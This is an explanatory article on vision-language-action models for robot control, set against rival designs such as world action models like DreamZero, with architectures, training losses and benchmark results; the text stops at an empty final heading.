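# Will vision-language-action models remain the dominant design for robot control?

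## What vision-language-action models are and how they became the standard

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a program that moves a robot in response to camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Its developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), a large neural network that has learned from images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands. Google DeepMind introduced the method and the name in 2023. By 2025 many of the best-known general-purpose robot models used this method, including those from the chip maker NVIDIA and the robotics company Physical Intelligence. By late 2026 four other designs were competing with VLAs, and it was no longer obvious that a VLM is the right starting point for controlling a robot.

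### Robot policies and the shortage of robot data

A robot policy is the program or network that turns what a robot senses, and often an instruction, into motor commands. It is written as p(a | o, l), where o is the observation (the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints), l is the instruction, and a is an action chunk, a short sequence of future motor commands. The policy is a probability distribution over chunks because there is usually more than one right way to reach for a cup.

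When engineers can define a score for a task, such as keeping a legged robot upright and moving, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves its score by trial and error. Household tasks vary so much in their goals and objects that a general score is hard to write. *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers on general-purpose manipulation turned to imitation. A person drives the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded commands *a* as probable as possible given the observations *o* and the language instruction *l*, by maximising the average of log p(*a* | *o*, *l*) over the recordings.

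Robot data is slow to collect. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robot data behind the first VLA took 13 robots 17 months to gather in an office kitchen. A year later, *OpenVLA* (2024) estimated that the largest collections of robot manipulation still held only 100,000 to a million examples. The vision and language networks from which the OpenVLA model started had probably learned from trillions of tokens, the small units into which such networks divide text and images. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one robot example is a whole attempt at a task and contains many images, but the gap is far too wide for this to account for it.

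*GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, explains that robot data grows only in proportion to human labour, because each recording normally needs an operator. NVIDIA's team had collected 88 hours of its own. Recordings from different robots are also hard to combine, because each embodiment, or robot body, has its own joints, hands and sensors. A recording of a two-fingered gripper, for example, does not show how a five-fingered hand should close. The paper calls the resulting separate datasets "data islands".

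VLAs try to get around the shortage of robot data by starting from a VLM trained on the web. Robot recordings from a few kitchens might show a few dozen cups, while the web has pictures of millions. If a VLM has already learned what cups and sinks look like and how people talk about them, the robot recordings need only supply the movement. *OpenVLA* adds two practical advantages. The network has the same architecture as an ordinary language model, so the software for training very large models works almost unchanged, and each better VLM gives robotics a better starting point without requiring more robot data.

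### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot on wheels to "put the cup in the sink". Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, gave robots of this kind very similar instructions. Their model, also called π0.5 (pronounced "pi oh five"), illustrates the steps between an instruction and the robot's movements.

The robot has four cameras, one facing forward, one facing back and one on each wrist. An image encoder cuts each picture into small patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The words of the instruction, the joint angles and the gripper positions are also turned into vectors. All of these vectors go into the backbone, the large pretrained network from which the policy starts. In a VLA, the backbone is the VLM. Each layer updates the vectors with information from one another. If training has gone well, the resulting features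 link the patches that show the cup to the word "cup".

Before it produces any movement, π0.5 generates a short text, the next subtask. Given the instruction "place the dishes in the sink", one such text was "pick up the cup"; for a single cup the same subtask would come first, and one about the sink would follow once the gripper held it. With s for the subtask, Black and colleagues factor the policy as

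p(a, s | o, l) = p(s | o, l) · p(a | o, s)

The last term, which produces the movement, does not contain l, so it depends on the subtask and not on the user's words. If the subtask leaves out a detail of the instruction, that detail cannot affect how the arms move. Many VLAs skip the subtask and generate actions directly from the instruction.

Next, the action expert, a smaller network, takes the backbone's features and outputs one action chunk, a sequence of continuous motor commands. In this model's predecessor, *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the expert has 300 million parameters and the backbone has 3 billion. A π0 chunk holds 50 commands, or one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 commands a second. On the π0.5 robots, each command consists of 18 or 19 numbers: target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base. Simple feedback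 controllers drive the motors towards these targets, and no other software plans a path or checks for collisions. Then the cameras supply new images and the cycle starts again.

Chunks exist partly because a network of this size is slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists 73 milliseconds per chunk for π0 on a desktop graphics card, which would allow about 14 separate commands a second rather than 50. Chunks also reduce the build-up of small errors from one command to the next. When Wu and colleagues raised the chunk from one command to eight in a deliberately simple VLA, its success rate on disturbed simulated scenes rose from 34.0% to 43.4%. The drawback is that the robot carries out each chunk using images that are already out of date, so if the cup slips halfway through, the correction has to wait for the next chunk.

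### Two ways to output actions

The older method treats actions as text. In RT-2 (Brohan et al.), a command specifies how far the hand should move and turn along each axis and how far the gripper should open. RT-2 divides the range of each of these seven quantities into 256 equal bins. If the hand could move up to 5 cm left or right in one step, for instance, each bin would be about 0.4 mm wide. A command becomes eight whole numbers, one for each quantity and one that signals whether the task is over. The network produces these numbers one after another, as it would produce words, and training penalises it by −log of the probability it gave the correct number.

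Outputting actions as tokens is appealing because it needs no new parts, but it is slow. The largest RT-2 model produced one to three commands a second on a cluster of processors in the cloud, and OpenVLA produced about six on a consumer graphics card. Later tokenisers compress a whole chunk of actions before converting it to tokens. Kadam and Parsa report that token-based VLAs caught up with those that output continuous actions with FAST, a 2025 method that uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in image compression.

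Flow matching, the other common way, produces the whole chunk at once as continuous numbers. In training, the program takes a recorded chunk a, draws random noise ε of the same shape, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. The action expert receives x together with the backbone's features and outputs v, an estimate of the direction that leads from the noise to the action. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over recordings, noise samples and values of τ:

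L = E ‖ v(x, o, l) − (a − ε) ‖²

(The π0 paper gives the target as ε − a, but its rule for generating actions adds v to get from noise to action, which works only with the sign used here.) On the robot, there is no recorded action to aim at, so the program starts with x as pure noise. It computes v, then moves x a tenth of the way by setting it to x + 0.1v. It does this ten times, and the final x is an action chunk.

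The noise helps the model avoid averaging different ways of doing a task. Suppose a bottle stands between the cup and the sink, and half of the human operators went round it on the left and half on the right. A network that learns to output a single best chunk under squared error will learn the average of the two routes, which runs into the bottle. With flow matching, different samples of noise can lead to different complete routes. How often this matters in practice is less clear. In the controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues, plain regression to a single chunk reached 85.4% on one set of simulated tasks, against 74.6% for binned tokens. At first it also did slightly better than diffusion-type methods, which include flow matching. Flow matching overtook it only after other parts of the model had improved. The simulated tasks may simply include few obstacles that can be passed on either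 side.

π0.5 combines the two methods. Black and colleagues first trained it on discrete tokens, because that makes training faster, and added a flow-matching expert in a second stage so that it would run faster on the robot. Kadam and Parsa call the flow-matching expert the current default in frontier systems.

### From RT-2 to GR00T N1

RT-2 appeared in July 2023, and its largest version had 55 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on robot recordings and web data together so that it would not lose what it had learned from the web. Over about 6,000 trials, the robot placed objects on particular numbers or icons that had not been used as targets in the robot data. When the model reasoned in text before acting, it also chose a rock as an improvised hammer. Web knowledge changed which objects the robot reached for, but its movements stayed within the range of the recordings. Much of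 the later argument about VLAs is about that limit.

OpenVLA made the method openly available in June 2024. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 970,000 recorded episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of data from many laboratories. Its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed 55-billion-parameter model trained on the same pool. The release of its weights, code and data probably mattered more than its success rate, because it let any laboratory with a good consumer graphics card adapt a VLA to its own robot.

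Four months later, Physical Intelligence's π0 replaced binned tokens with flow matching and was trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven kinds of robot. After further training on specific tasks, it could fold laundry from a crumpled heap and assemble boxes. These tasks took far more dexterity than earlier VLAs, which issued only a few commands a second, had shown.

GR00T N1 followed in March 2025 and brought the design to humanoids. Its VLM runs ten times a second, and a separate flow-matching network uses the VLM's features to output 120 movement commands a second. The developers trained video generators on 88 hours of teleoperation data and used them to produce 827 hours of synthetic robot video. They also generated 780,000 trajectories in a physics simulator in 11 hours. Some of the training data therefore already came from video generation and simulation, two of the VLA's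 later rivals. NVIDIA released the weights under a permissive licence.

In April 2025, robots controlled by π0.5 put dishes in sinks and laundry in baskets in three homes that were not in the model's training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing household work, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. In mock homes, a version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

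These results are dated, and they show how the design became the standard better than they show what it can do today. Kadam and Parsa describe successors trained on 20,000 hours of robot recordings, and others that add 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Of the five models here, π0.5 has remained the most competitive, and researchers still use it as the main baseline for new models.

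### The rivals, and four senses of "dominant"

Four designs now compete with the VLA. World action models (WAMs) start from a video or image generator and learn to predict future observations as well as actions. Latent planners predict an action's outcome as compressed features and search for actions whose predicted outcome matches a goal. Simulation-trained controllers learn in a physics simulator and then run on a physical robot (sim-to-real transfer). They include the whole-body controllers that keep legged robots balanced. General reasoning models are frontier language models that direct a robot themselves, although they were not built for robots.

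The line between VLAs and other robot-control designs is blurry. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, receives images of its next subgoal from a small world model, which predicts how a scene will change. It still counts as a VLA because VLAs are usually defined by their backbone, and π0.7's is a vision-language model.

Whether VLAs "remain dominant" depends on what one counts. Measured by how much new research starts from a VLM, their lead has already narrowed. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer site, describes a personal research digest in which new VLA papers appeared almost every day in 2025 and papers on world action models (WAMs) now appear almost daily as well. One person's reading list is weak evidence about a field, but it fits the number of new WAMs in Kadam and Parsa's survey.

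Leading developers have to choose a design for their main models. NVIDIA expects the cost of training at scale to make most teams prioritize one kind of backbone, so decisions at a few firms could greatly change which design is most common among these models while the count of papers hardly changed. The result is different again for deployed robots. An arm that repeats a programmed path works without a VLM, as does a four-legged robot that walks using a simulation-trained controller, and a design can be common in conference papers for years before it runs on many commercial robots.

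The remaining sense concerns control rather than numbers, meaning which component determines what the robot tries to do. On humanoids, one component often sets the goal while another produces the movement. Kadam and Parsa describe LeVERB, a system in which a vision-language policy issues compact codes for what to do and a controller trained by reinforcement learning turns them into balanced whole-body motion. A VLM could keep setting the goal in such systems even if it no longer produced any motor commands. This sense also bears most directly on inherited alignment, the idea that a robot policy keeps the values and refusals trained into the language model it is built on, because a refusal does little good in a component that doesn't affect the goal.

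### The benchmarks

Comparisons between these designs rest largely on five test suites, which differ a good deal in what a high score means.

In *LIBERO* (2023), Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks to study how a robot keeps old skills while it learns new ones. The tasks are in groups that vary the layout, the objects, the goal or all of these, and each task has 50 teleoperated demonstrations. Most VLA developers simply train on the demonstrations and test in nearly the same scenes. Recent models, including some with no earlier robot training, score between 97% and 99%, and Kadam and Parsa conclude that LIBERO can no longer show what large-scale pretraining adds.

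*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of that success remains when conditions change. It varied the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the arrangement of objects. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. Changing the wording did less harm than expected because the models made little use of the instruction. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the experimenters asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models tended to keep reaching for the soup. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and scores have since recovered. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% for a world action model, 2.1 points above π0.5.

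RoboTwin 2.0 tests two-armed manipulation, with 50 simulated tasks on five robot bodies and random changes of clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy trained only on real-world recordings can handle scenes it has never seen. Its 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks require recognising colours, kinds and sizes, handling skills such as stacking and turning objects upright, and understanding relations such as counts and positions. Scores are far lower than on LIBERO because nobody trains on the test scenes. In the first results, from April 2026, π0.5 led with 28.0%, and GR00T N1.6, a successor of GR00T N1, scored 7.2%.

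*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same policies in simulation and on physical robots. It has 42 simulated two-armed tasks, which cover generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences of steps and open-ended instructions, and 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot. In one memory task, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot must later pick a matching one from those that follow. A policy that uses only the current camera image, as most VLAs do, cannot identify the match.

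## The case that language backbones will last

Besides the knowledge that a VLM brings from the web, defenders of VLAs point out that people state tasks in language. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley who co-founded Physical Intelligence, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine imagines giving a household robot one standing order to follow for months: dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays, and a check-in every Monday about the shopping. It would be hard to give such an order in anything but language.

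People can also use language to teach a robot. Once π0.5 was good enough, Levine's team found that they could improve it by standing beside the robot and telling it each next step, without operating it by remote control. Web pretraining also supplies some common sense about consequences. In Levine's example, a VLM that sees a sign warning of a slippery floor can guess what happens to someone who walks there, so a robot that uses the VLM doesn't have to fall to learn it.

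The defenders also expect each better VLM to improve robots. π0 started from Google's PaliGemma, and π0.7 starts from the newer Gemma 3. But Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), who are among the defenders, point out in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that the most powerful VLMs have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes them hard to run in real time. Robots therefore benefit directly only from progress in small models.

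Understanding words is not enough to set VLAs apart, because video generators accept written prompts too. For the case for language backbones to hold, the VLM's knowledge must survive robot training and affect what the robot does.

### Keeping what the language model knew

The features a VLM learned from the web don't automatically survive robot training. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors are large and mostly reflect its own lack of training. Ordinary training sends corrections for those errors into the backbone, where they can damage the web-learned features. Driess and colleagues show a robot running π0 that ignored an instruction to put a spoon in a bin and grasped a piece of trash instead.

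The simplest way to protect the backbone is to freeze it and train only the expert. Driess and colleagues tried this, and the policy scored 0%. The VLM had never learned from robot data, and its features lacked what the expert needed to control an arm.

Their own method, knowledge insulation, gives the backbone a different way to learn about actions. The backbone learns to predict the recorded actions as FAST tokens, while the expert learns the same actions through flow matching. Write θ for the backbone's parameters, φ for the expert's, and h(θ) for the backbone features that the expert reads. The total loss is then

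L(θ, φ) = L_token(θ) + α · L_flow(φ, sg[h(θ)])

The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes the features on unchanged when the network runs, but training treats them as constants. The derivative of L_flow with respect to θ is therefore zero, and only the token loss can alter the backbone. *FineART* (2026), on a model for two-armed robots, gives the proof. The expert reads the backbone only through the keys and values of the attention layers, the vectors that carry information from one part of a transformer to another. A stop-gradient on those vectors in every layer therefore blocks every path by which the gradient of L_flow could reach the backbone.

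Driess and colleagues also prevent the action tokens and the continuous actions from attending to each other. Both encode the same movement, so the model could otherwise infer one from the other. On the robot, only the expert produces the movement. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens instead, needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement and took twice as long to clear a table.

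The insulation is only partial. The method blocks corrections from the expert, but the backbone still changes because the token loss teaches it about actions. To limit the remaining drift, Driess and colleagues mixed ordinary vision-language data into the training, such as captions, questions about pictures and the locations of objects. RT-2 had already used this approach, called co-training. It mattered most when a robot had to put objects that were absent from its robot data into a drawer. In the table-clearing test, co-training gave good language following even without the stop-gradient, so the two measures partly substitute for each other.

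The clearest gain was in training speed. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on the table task, while insulation adds only about 20% to the computation needed for training. The evidence on final performance is more mixed. On a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, but the margin of 0.09 on each score is too large to show which is better. Language following improved but remained "far from perfect". Driess and colleagues suspect that the robot data is the cause, because if people nearly always do the same thing in a given scene, a network can predict the action from the picture without using the words.

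Other teams have adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026), on robots for scientific laboratories, applies it to Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter VLM. The paper gives the same reason, that corrections from the flow loss would weaken the model's ability to understand instructions and recognise rare instruments.

### How π0.7 uses its prompt

π0.7 is the strongest single exhibit for the defenders. Physical Intelligence still listed it as its newest named model in October 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a backbone that starts from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and an action expert with 860 million parameters, about 5 billion in total. They trained it with knowledge insulation. The policy sees up to four camera views, each with up to six past frames taken a second apart, and outputs chunks of 50 commands. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 of them before it switches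 to a new chunk.

π0.7 differs from the company's earlier models more in its prompt than in its architecture. The earlier models received a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive the current subtask, the control mode, labels for how well and how fast to work, and pictures of what the scene should look like next. In one example, the task is to peel vegetables, the subtask is to pick up the peeler, and the labels specify a length of 8,000 time steps (160 seconds at 50 commands a second), a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes.

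The labels let Ai and colleagues train on recordings that other developers would throw away. If half the recordings of a task are clumsy, a policy that learns from all of them without labels learns to be clumsy about half the time. If each recording has a score, the policy can learn what a 2 and a 5 look like, and the software on the robot always sets the score to 5. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by training eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. Adding worse recordings kept improving the policy trained with labels, but could make the one trained without them worse.

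The subgoal images come from a separate world model, which takes the camera views and the subtask and generates a picture of the finished subtask for up to three of the cameras. It starts from BAGEL, an image generator and editor with 14 billion parameters, which makes it nearly three times the size of the policy, though Ai and colleagues call it lightweight. Generating a set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards. The robot keeps moving meanwhile, and the policy gets new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. During training, only a quarter of the examples included subgoal images, because they make the problem much easier. With them, the policy only has to work out which movement leads from the current scene to the scene a moment later, as an inverse dynamics model does.

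### What π0.7 could and could not do

Ai and colleagues first compared π0.7 with specialists, which were versions of an earlier model that the company had tuned by reinforcement learning for one task each. On making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, the single general model roughly matched the specialists' success rates, and it finished more laundry and boxes per hour. π0.7 learned some of that skill from the specialists, since its training data included recordings of them. When Ai and colleagues removed the recordings of autonomous robots, performance fell on all of these tasks.

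The tests of instruction following bear more directly on the language backbone. Ai and colleagues ran a test similar to the one with soup and tomato sauce in LIBERO-Plus. Their training data had many examples of robots putting trash in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 complied far more often than π0.5 or π0.6. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its training data only showed food moving the other way. Verbal instructions were not enough for this task, and generated subgoal images were critical for success.

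The hardest test on new robots was folding a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, heavy industrial machines for which the company had no laundry recordings. With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with this one, tried the same task by remote control. With three attempts each and no practice, they succeeded in 80.6%. Thirty attempts leave a standard error of about seven points, and practised operators would presumably do better, so the result suggests that π0.7 roughly matches skilled operators on their first tries. π0.7 also used a different technique, which may matter more than its success rate. Operators of the smaller robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, while π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

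π0.7 did worst on new tasks. It managed some short ones for which nobody had deliberately collected data, such as pressing down a French press, but needed help with longer ones. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts, did part of the job and stopped, according to the company's own post, *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then trained a second copy of the model to produce those steps itself, without recording any new arm movements, and the robot performed about as well as it had with a person's help.

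Sources disagree about how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some episodes from DROID, a public dataset. It judged them all quite different from the test. The Decoder disagreed in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* after looking at the DROID clip, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Those steps make up most of the sweet potato task. Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. They put the success rate at 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with often over 90% on familiar tasks.

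These results support π0.7 more directly than they support language backbones. Ai and colleagues never trained the same recipe on a different kind of backbone, and they changed the data, the prompts and the VLM together. One of their experiments points to the robot data instead, since removing the fifth of it with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. The coaching does show that a policy can turn unfamiliar sentences into useful movement, and that a written plan can replace new demonstrations. Physical Intelligence hopes to have a model think through an unfamiliar task, try it and revise the plan, so that better reasoning improves its physical skill, but π0.7 doesn't yet do this by itself.

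### Are world models rivals or parts?

π0.7 already borrows from a world model, and some defenders conclude that the contest is over. Guo Yandong, who founded and runs the Chinese company AI² Robotics, told a Beijing conference in June 2026 that a world model is a core component of a VLA and not a competing route. That claim is also the title of the trade report on the talk, 智东西's *智平方郭彦东：世界模型并非VLA的竞争路线，而是核心组成部分* (2026), which is friendly to his company.

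Guo argues that a robot needs both a language model and a world model, so he would merge them. To make tea, a robot has to fetch the tea bag before it pours the water, and a language model handles that kind of ordering more easily. A world model is better at predicting the next second or two, such as that a cup near the edge of a table may fall. It can also generate training examples that people forget to record, such as cups at the edge of the table when every recording has them in the middle. Guo's company and Peking University built a merged system, Video2Act, in 2025. 智东西 reports that it beat a comparable Silicon Valley model by more than 30%, but doesn't name that model or the test.

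Guo also redefines a VLA as any end-to-end architecture that learns from large amounts of data and combines several kinds of input. The usual definition, which NVIDIA also uses, is narrower and classifies a model by its backbone. A policy built entirely on a video generator is a VLA by Guo's definition, so VLAs would still dominate even if every developer dropped vision-language models. The absorption argument can't turn out false under this definition, so it can't be used to predict which backbone will last.

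The tea example implies that the best robots will combine a language model with a predictor of physical change. π0.7 supports the case for the predictor, since subgoal images helped a VLM-based policy with complex instructions, reversed tasks and new robots. The language model's role is less certain, because making tea requires one somewhere in the robot but not necessarily in the network that moves the arms. A separate language model could put the steps in order and pass each one to a policy built on a video generator. If that design became dominant, Guo's forecast would be correct, but the VLA as most researchers define it would have been replaced.

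Advocates of world models can also claim this merger as support for their view, and OpenMOSS's *π0.7* page appears in a catalogue of world action models. By the usual definition, though, the model is still a VLA, and it can work without the images. Half of BAGEL's 14 billion parameters are a language model that interprets the scene, so the knowledge π0.7 gains through images also depends partly on language. Kadam and Parsa take a more modest view than Guo. They treat VLAs that also generate goal images as a transition to world action models, which leaves open where that transition ends.

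### Description and dynamics

Critics of language backbones say that image-text pretraining teaches a network to describe a scene but not to predict how it will change. A caption may mention that someone is pouring water, but it rarely records how far the jug has tipped or how soon the glass will overflow. Researchers at Meta and New York University make the point more generally in "Beyond Language Modeling". According to The Decoder, they call text a lossy compression of reality and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who learn to describe shadows without seeing the objects that cast them. The failure of the frozen backbone fits this view but doesn't prove it, because Driess and colleagues did not try a frozen video model, which might have failed too.

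Levine used the same image in the 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* but drew a different lesson from it, which a reader's notes on the essay, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, summarize. People write text, so predicting the next word has let models copy concepts that people had already worked out. Predicting the next frame of video recorded by a camera has produced much less useful representations. This explains why a developer might prefer a language backbone even for a physical job. But it only partly defends that choice, because according to the notes, Levine also says that language models copy human behaviour without acquiring the abilities behind it.

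The more practical reply is that a backbone doesn't need to understand dynamics before robot training begins. π0.7 gets information about movement from robot recordings, first-person human video and past camera frames, and it can use predictions from an image generator when needed. The model can learn from web data what "the fruit on the largest plate" means and from robot data how to reach for it. Critics are right that VLMs lack an understanding of dynamics, but if this division of labour works, that gap doesn't matter.

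Whether a VLA works depends on how many robot recordings it needs. It has to use these scarce recordings to learn how objects slide, fold and fall, which a video generator may already have learned from the web. World action models such as DreamZero are built on video generators in the hope that they will need far fewer recordings.

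## The case for building robot policies on video models

A video generator takes a picture and a written prompt and produces the frames that should come next. If the picture comes from a robot's cameras and the prompt is "put the cup in the sink", the output is a short video of the robot doing the job. The video shows much that a caption leaves out, such as how far the wrist turns and when the fingers close. It doesn't contain the motor commands that would make the real robot move the same way, so a world action model (WAM) has to supply those as well.

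### From predicted video to movement

A VLA learns only the action distribution, p(a | o, l). A WAM also predicts o′, the observations over the next second or two. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, the paper on NVIDIA's DreamZero, split the joint probability into two terms:

p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) · p(a | o, o′)

The video term, p(o′ | o, l), predicts what the scene will look like if the robot follows the instruction. The action term, p(a | o, o′), is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the commands that lead from the present scene to the predicted one. The action term omits the instruction, as did the term that produced π0.5's movements, so the equation is exact only if the predicted frames contain everything in the instruction that affects the movement. "Hold the cup gently" might not meet this condition, because a gentle grip and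 a firm one can look alike on camera.

Summing the joint probability over every possible future gives p(a | o, l) again, so a WAM and a VLA could in principle be the same policy. In practice, they differ in the training data they can use. To learn p(a | o, l) directly, a network needs recordings that include motor commands. The video term needs only video with a description, and a pretrained generator has already learned from web-scale amounts of it. The model still has to learn from robot recordings what the particular robot looks like in motion and which commands produce which motion. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that this takes fewer examples than learning a whole policy.

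The most literal way to build such a policy is with two separate networks. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes this approach for its humanoid robot, NEO. 1X took a video generator with 14 billion parameters and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human video before adapting it to NEO. At run time, the generator takes a prompt and a starting frame and produces a video of the intended movement. An inverse dynamics model extracts the trajectory from the video, and NEO carries it out. 1X also uses the inverse dynamics model to reject videos showing movements that NEO can't physically make. However, ordinary video training doesn't teach the generator to render the details required to extract a trajectory.

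### Inside DreamZero

DreamZero puts both terms into one network. Its backbone is Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a still image and a prompt. Ye and colleagues changed the model as little as they could. They join the views from all cameras into a single frame, so the network still receives ordinary video. An encoder compresses the frames into latents, which are much smaller arrays of numbers. The only new parts are encoders for joint positions and actions, and a decoder that turns the network's output back into commands.

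Training uses flow matching, as it does for π0's action expert, but on video and commands together. Let z be the latents of a recorded video clip and a the commands that go with it. Training mixes z with random noise ε_z and a with random noise ε_a, in the same proportion τ, to give z_τ and a_τ.

The network u then estimates the direction from noise to recording for both, and the loss is the weighted squared error of the combined estimate:

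L = E [ w(τ) ‖ u(z_τ, a_τ; C, l, q, τ) − (z − ε_z, a − ε_a) ‖² ]

C denotes the earlier segments of the same recording, without noise, q the joint positions, and w(τ) a fixed weight. Because one network removes the noise from both video and actions, a partly denoised image of fingers closing on a handle and a partly denoised command to close the gripper can influence each other at every step. Ye and colleagues chose this design because separate video and action components can become misaligned.

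When controlling a robot, DreamZero starts from pure noise and generates both 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 commands that should produce it. After the robot carries out the commands, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real camera images. If the predicted video showed the cup in the gripper but the cup slipped, the next prediction starts from the slipped cup. Long generated videos normally go wrong because each error feeds into the next, but a robot with cameras can avoid most of that. The memory covers only about six seconds, so DreamZero would need a separate planner for long jobs.

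A policy built on a video model can produce useful commands before the video is finished. When Ye and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from four to one, DreamZero's progress on clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%. They then trained a variant, DreamZero-Flash, to produce clean commands while the video was still mostly noise, and it reached 74% in a single step. Each figure comes from only a few trials, so the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from features the network forms before the video is finished.

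### DreamZero against two VLAs

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and supermarkets. Developers of VLAs usually ask operators to repeat each task many times, but these operators did varied, useful work. An average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks. The researchers compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. They trained two versions of each VLA on the same 500 hours as DreamZero, one starting from the developer's robot-trained weights and the other from a VLM with no robot training.

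The tests used rooms and objects that were absent from the training data. On ten familiar tasks, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the steps on average, against 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten tasks that were not in the recordings, including ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%. VLAs without earlier robot training scored close to zero on both sets of tasks. Those with it often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction, much like the models in LIBERO-Plus that kept reaching for the soup.

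These scores include credit for partly finished tasks. Complete successes are rarer, and the evidence for them is more limited. Ye and colleagues also trained DreamZero on DROID, a dataset recorded on the single-armed Franka robot, and tested it twice on each of 20 tasks with unfamiliar verbs. DreamZero completed the task in nine of 40 attempts, compared with five for GR00T N1.6 and three for π0.5.

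DreamZero's lead also shrank after further training on 12 to 40 hours of a single task. The robot-trained VLAs then did about as well at folding shirts and clearing tables, and DreamZero stayed clearly ahead only at packing fruit. If that pattern holds, a video backbone is most useful to developers whose robots face new tasks, and much less useful to those who can record the same task hundreds of times.

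Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of the recordings. They argue that a VLA has to infer how things move from scattered pairs of images and commands, while DreamZero already has a model of this. DreamZero did do better with varied data, reaching 50% on easy pick-and-place tasks against 33% with the same number of hours of repetitive data. But variety can't fully explain the VLAs' failure, because the ones without earlier robot training also failed to grasp reliably after many hours of recordings of one task. A score of zero on picking up fruit is surprising for a design that has worked in many laboratories, and it may be partly due to how those VLAs were set up.

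DreamZero usually fails because of errors in the video it generates. Ye and colleagues found that the robot faithfully carries out whatever the video shows, including the mistakes. A version with 5 billion parameters hallucinated more and scored 21% on the pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the full model. They conclude that better video generators will directly make better robots, just as defenders of VLAs say better VLMs will.

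### Learning from other bodies

The video part of DreamZero's loss needs no commands, so the model can learn from footage of another robot or a person doing a task. Ye and colleagues recorded 20 minutes of another robot, the two-armed YAM, and 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks. They trained DreamZero further on each set separately, using only the video part of the loss for the new footage. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot footage and to 54.3% with the human footage. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so neither gain is much larger than its uncertainty. The footage also showed the same tasks as the test, so we can infer little from these results about tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

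Moving DreamZero itself to a new robot, YAM, took 30 minutes of recordings, which covered 55 episodes and 11 tasks. The model could then control YAM and follow instructions about objects not in the recordings, such as pumpkins, teddy bears and paper bags. The AgiBot and YAM look alike, with two arms and simple parallel grippers, and Ye and colleagues say this partly explains the quick transfer. They expect a robot with more joints to need more data, because more combinations of commands could produce a given picture. Humanlike hands might make up for that, since there is much more video of human hands at work.

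### Other ways to join video and action

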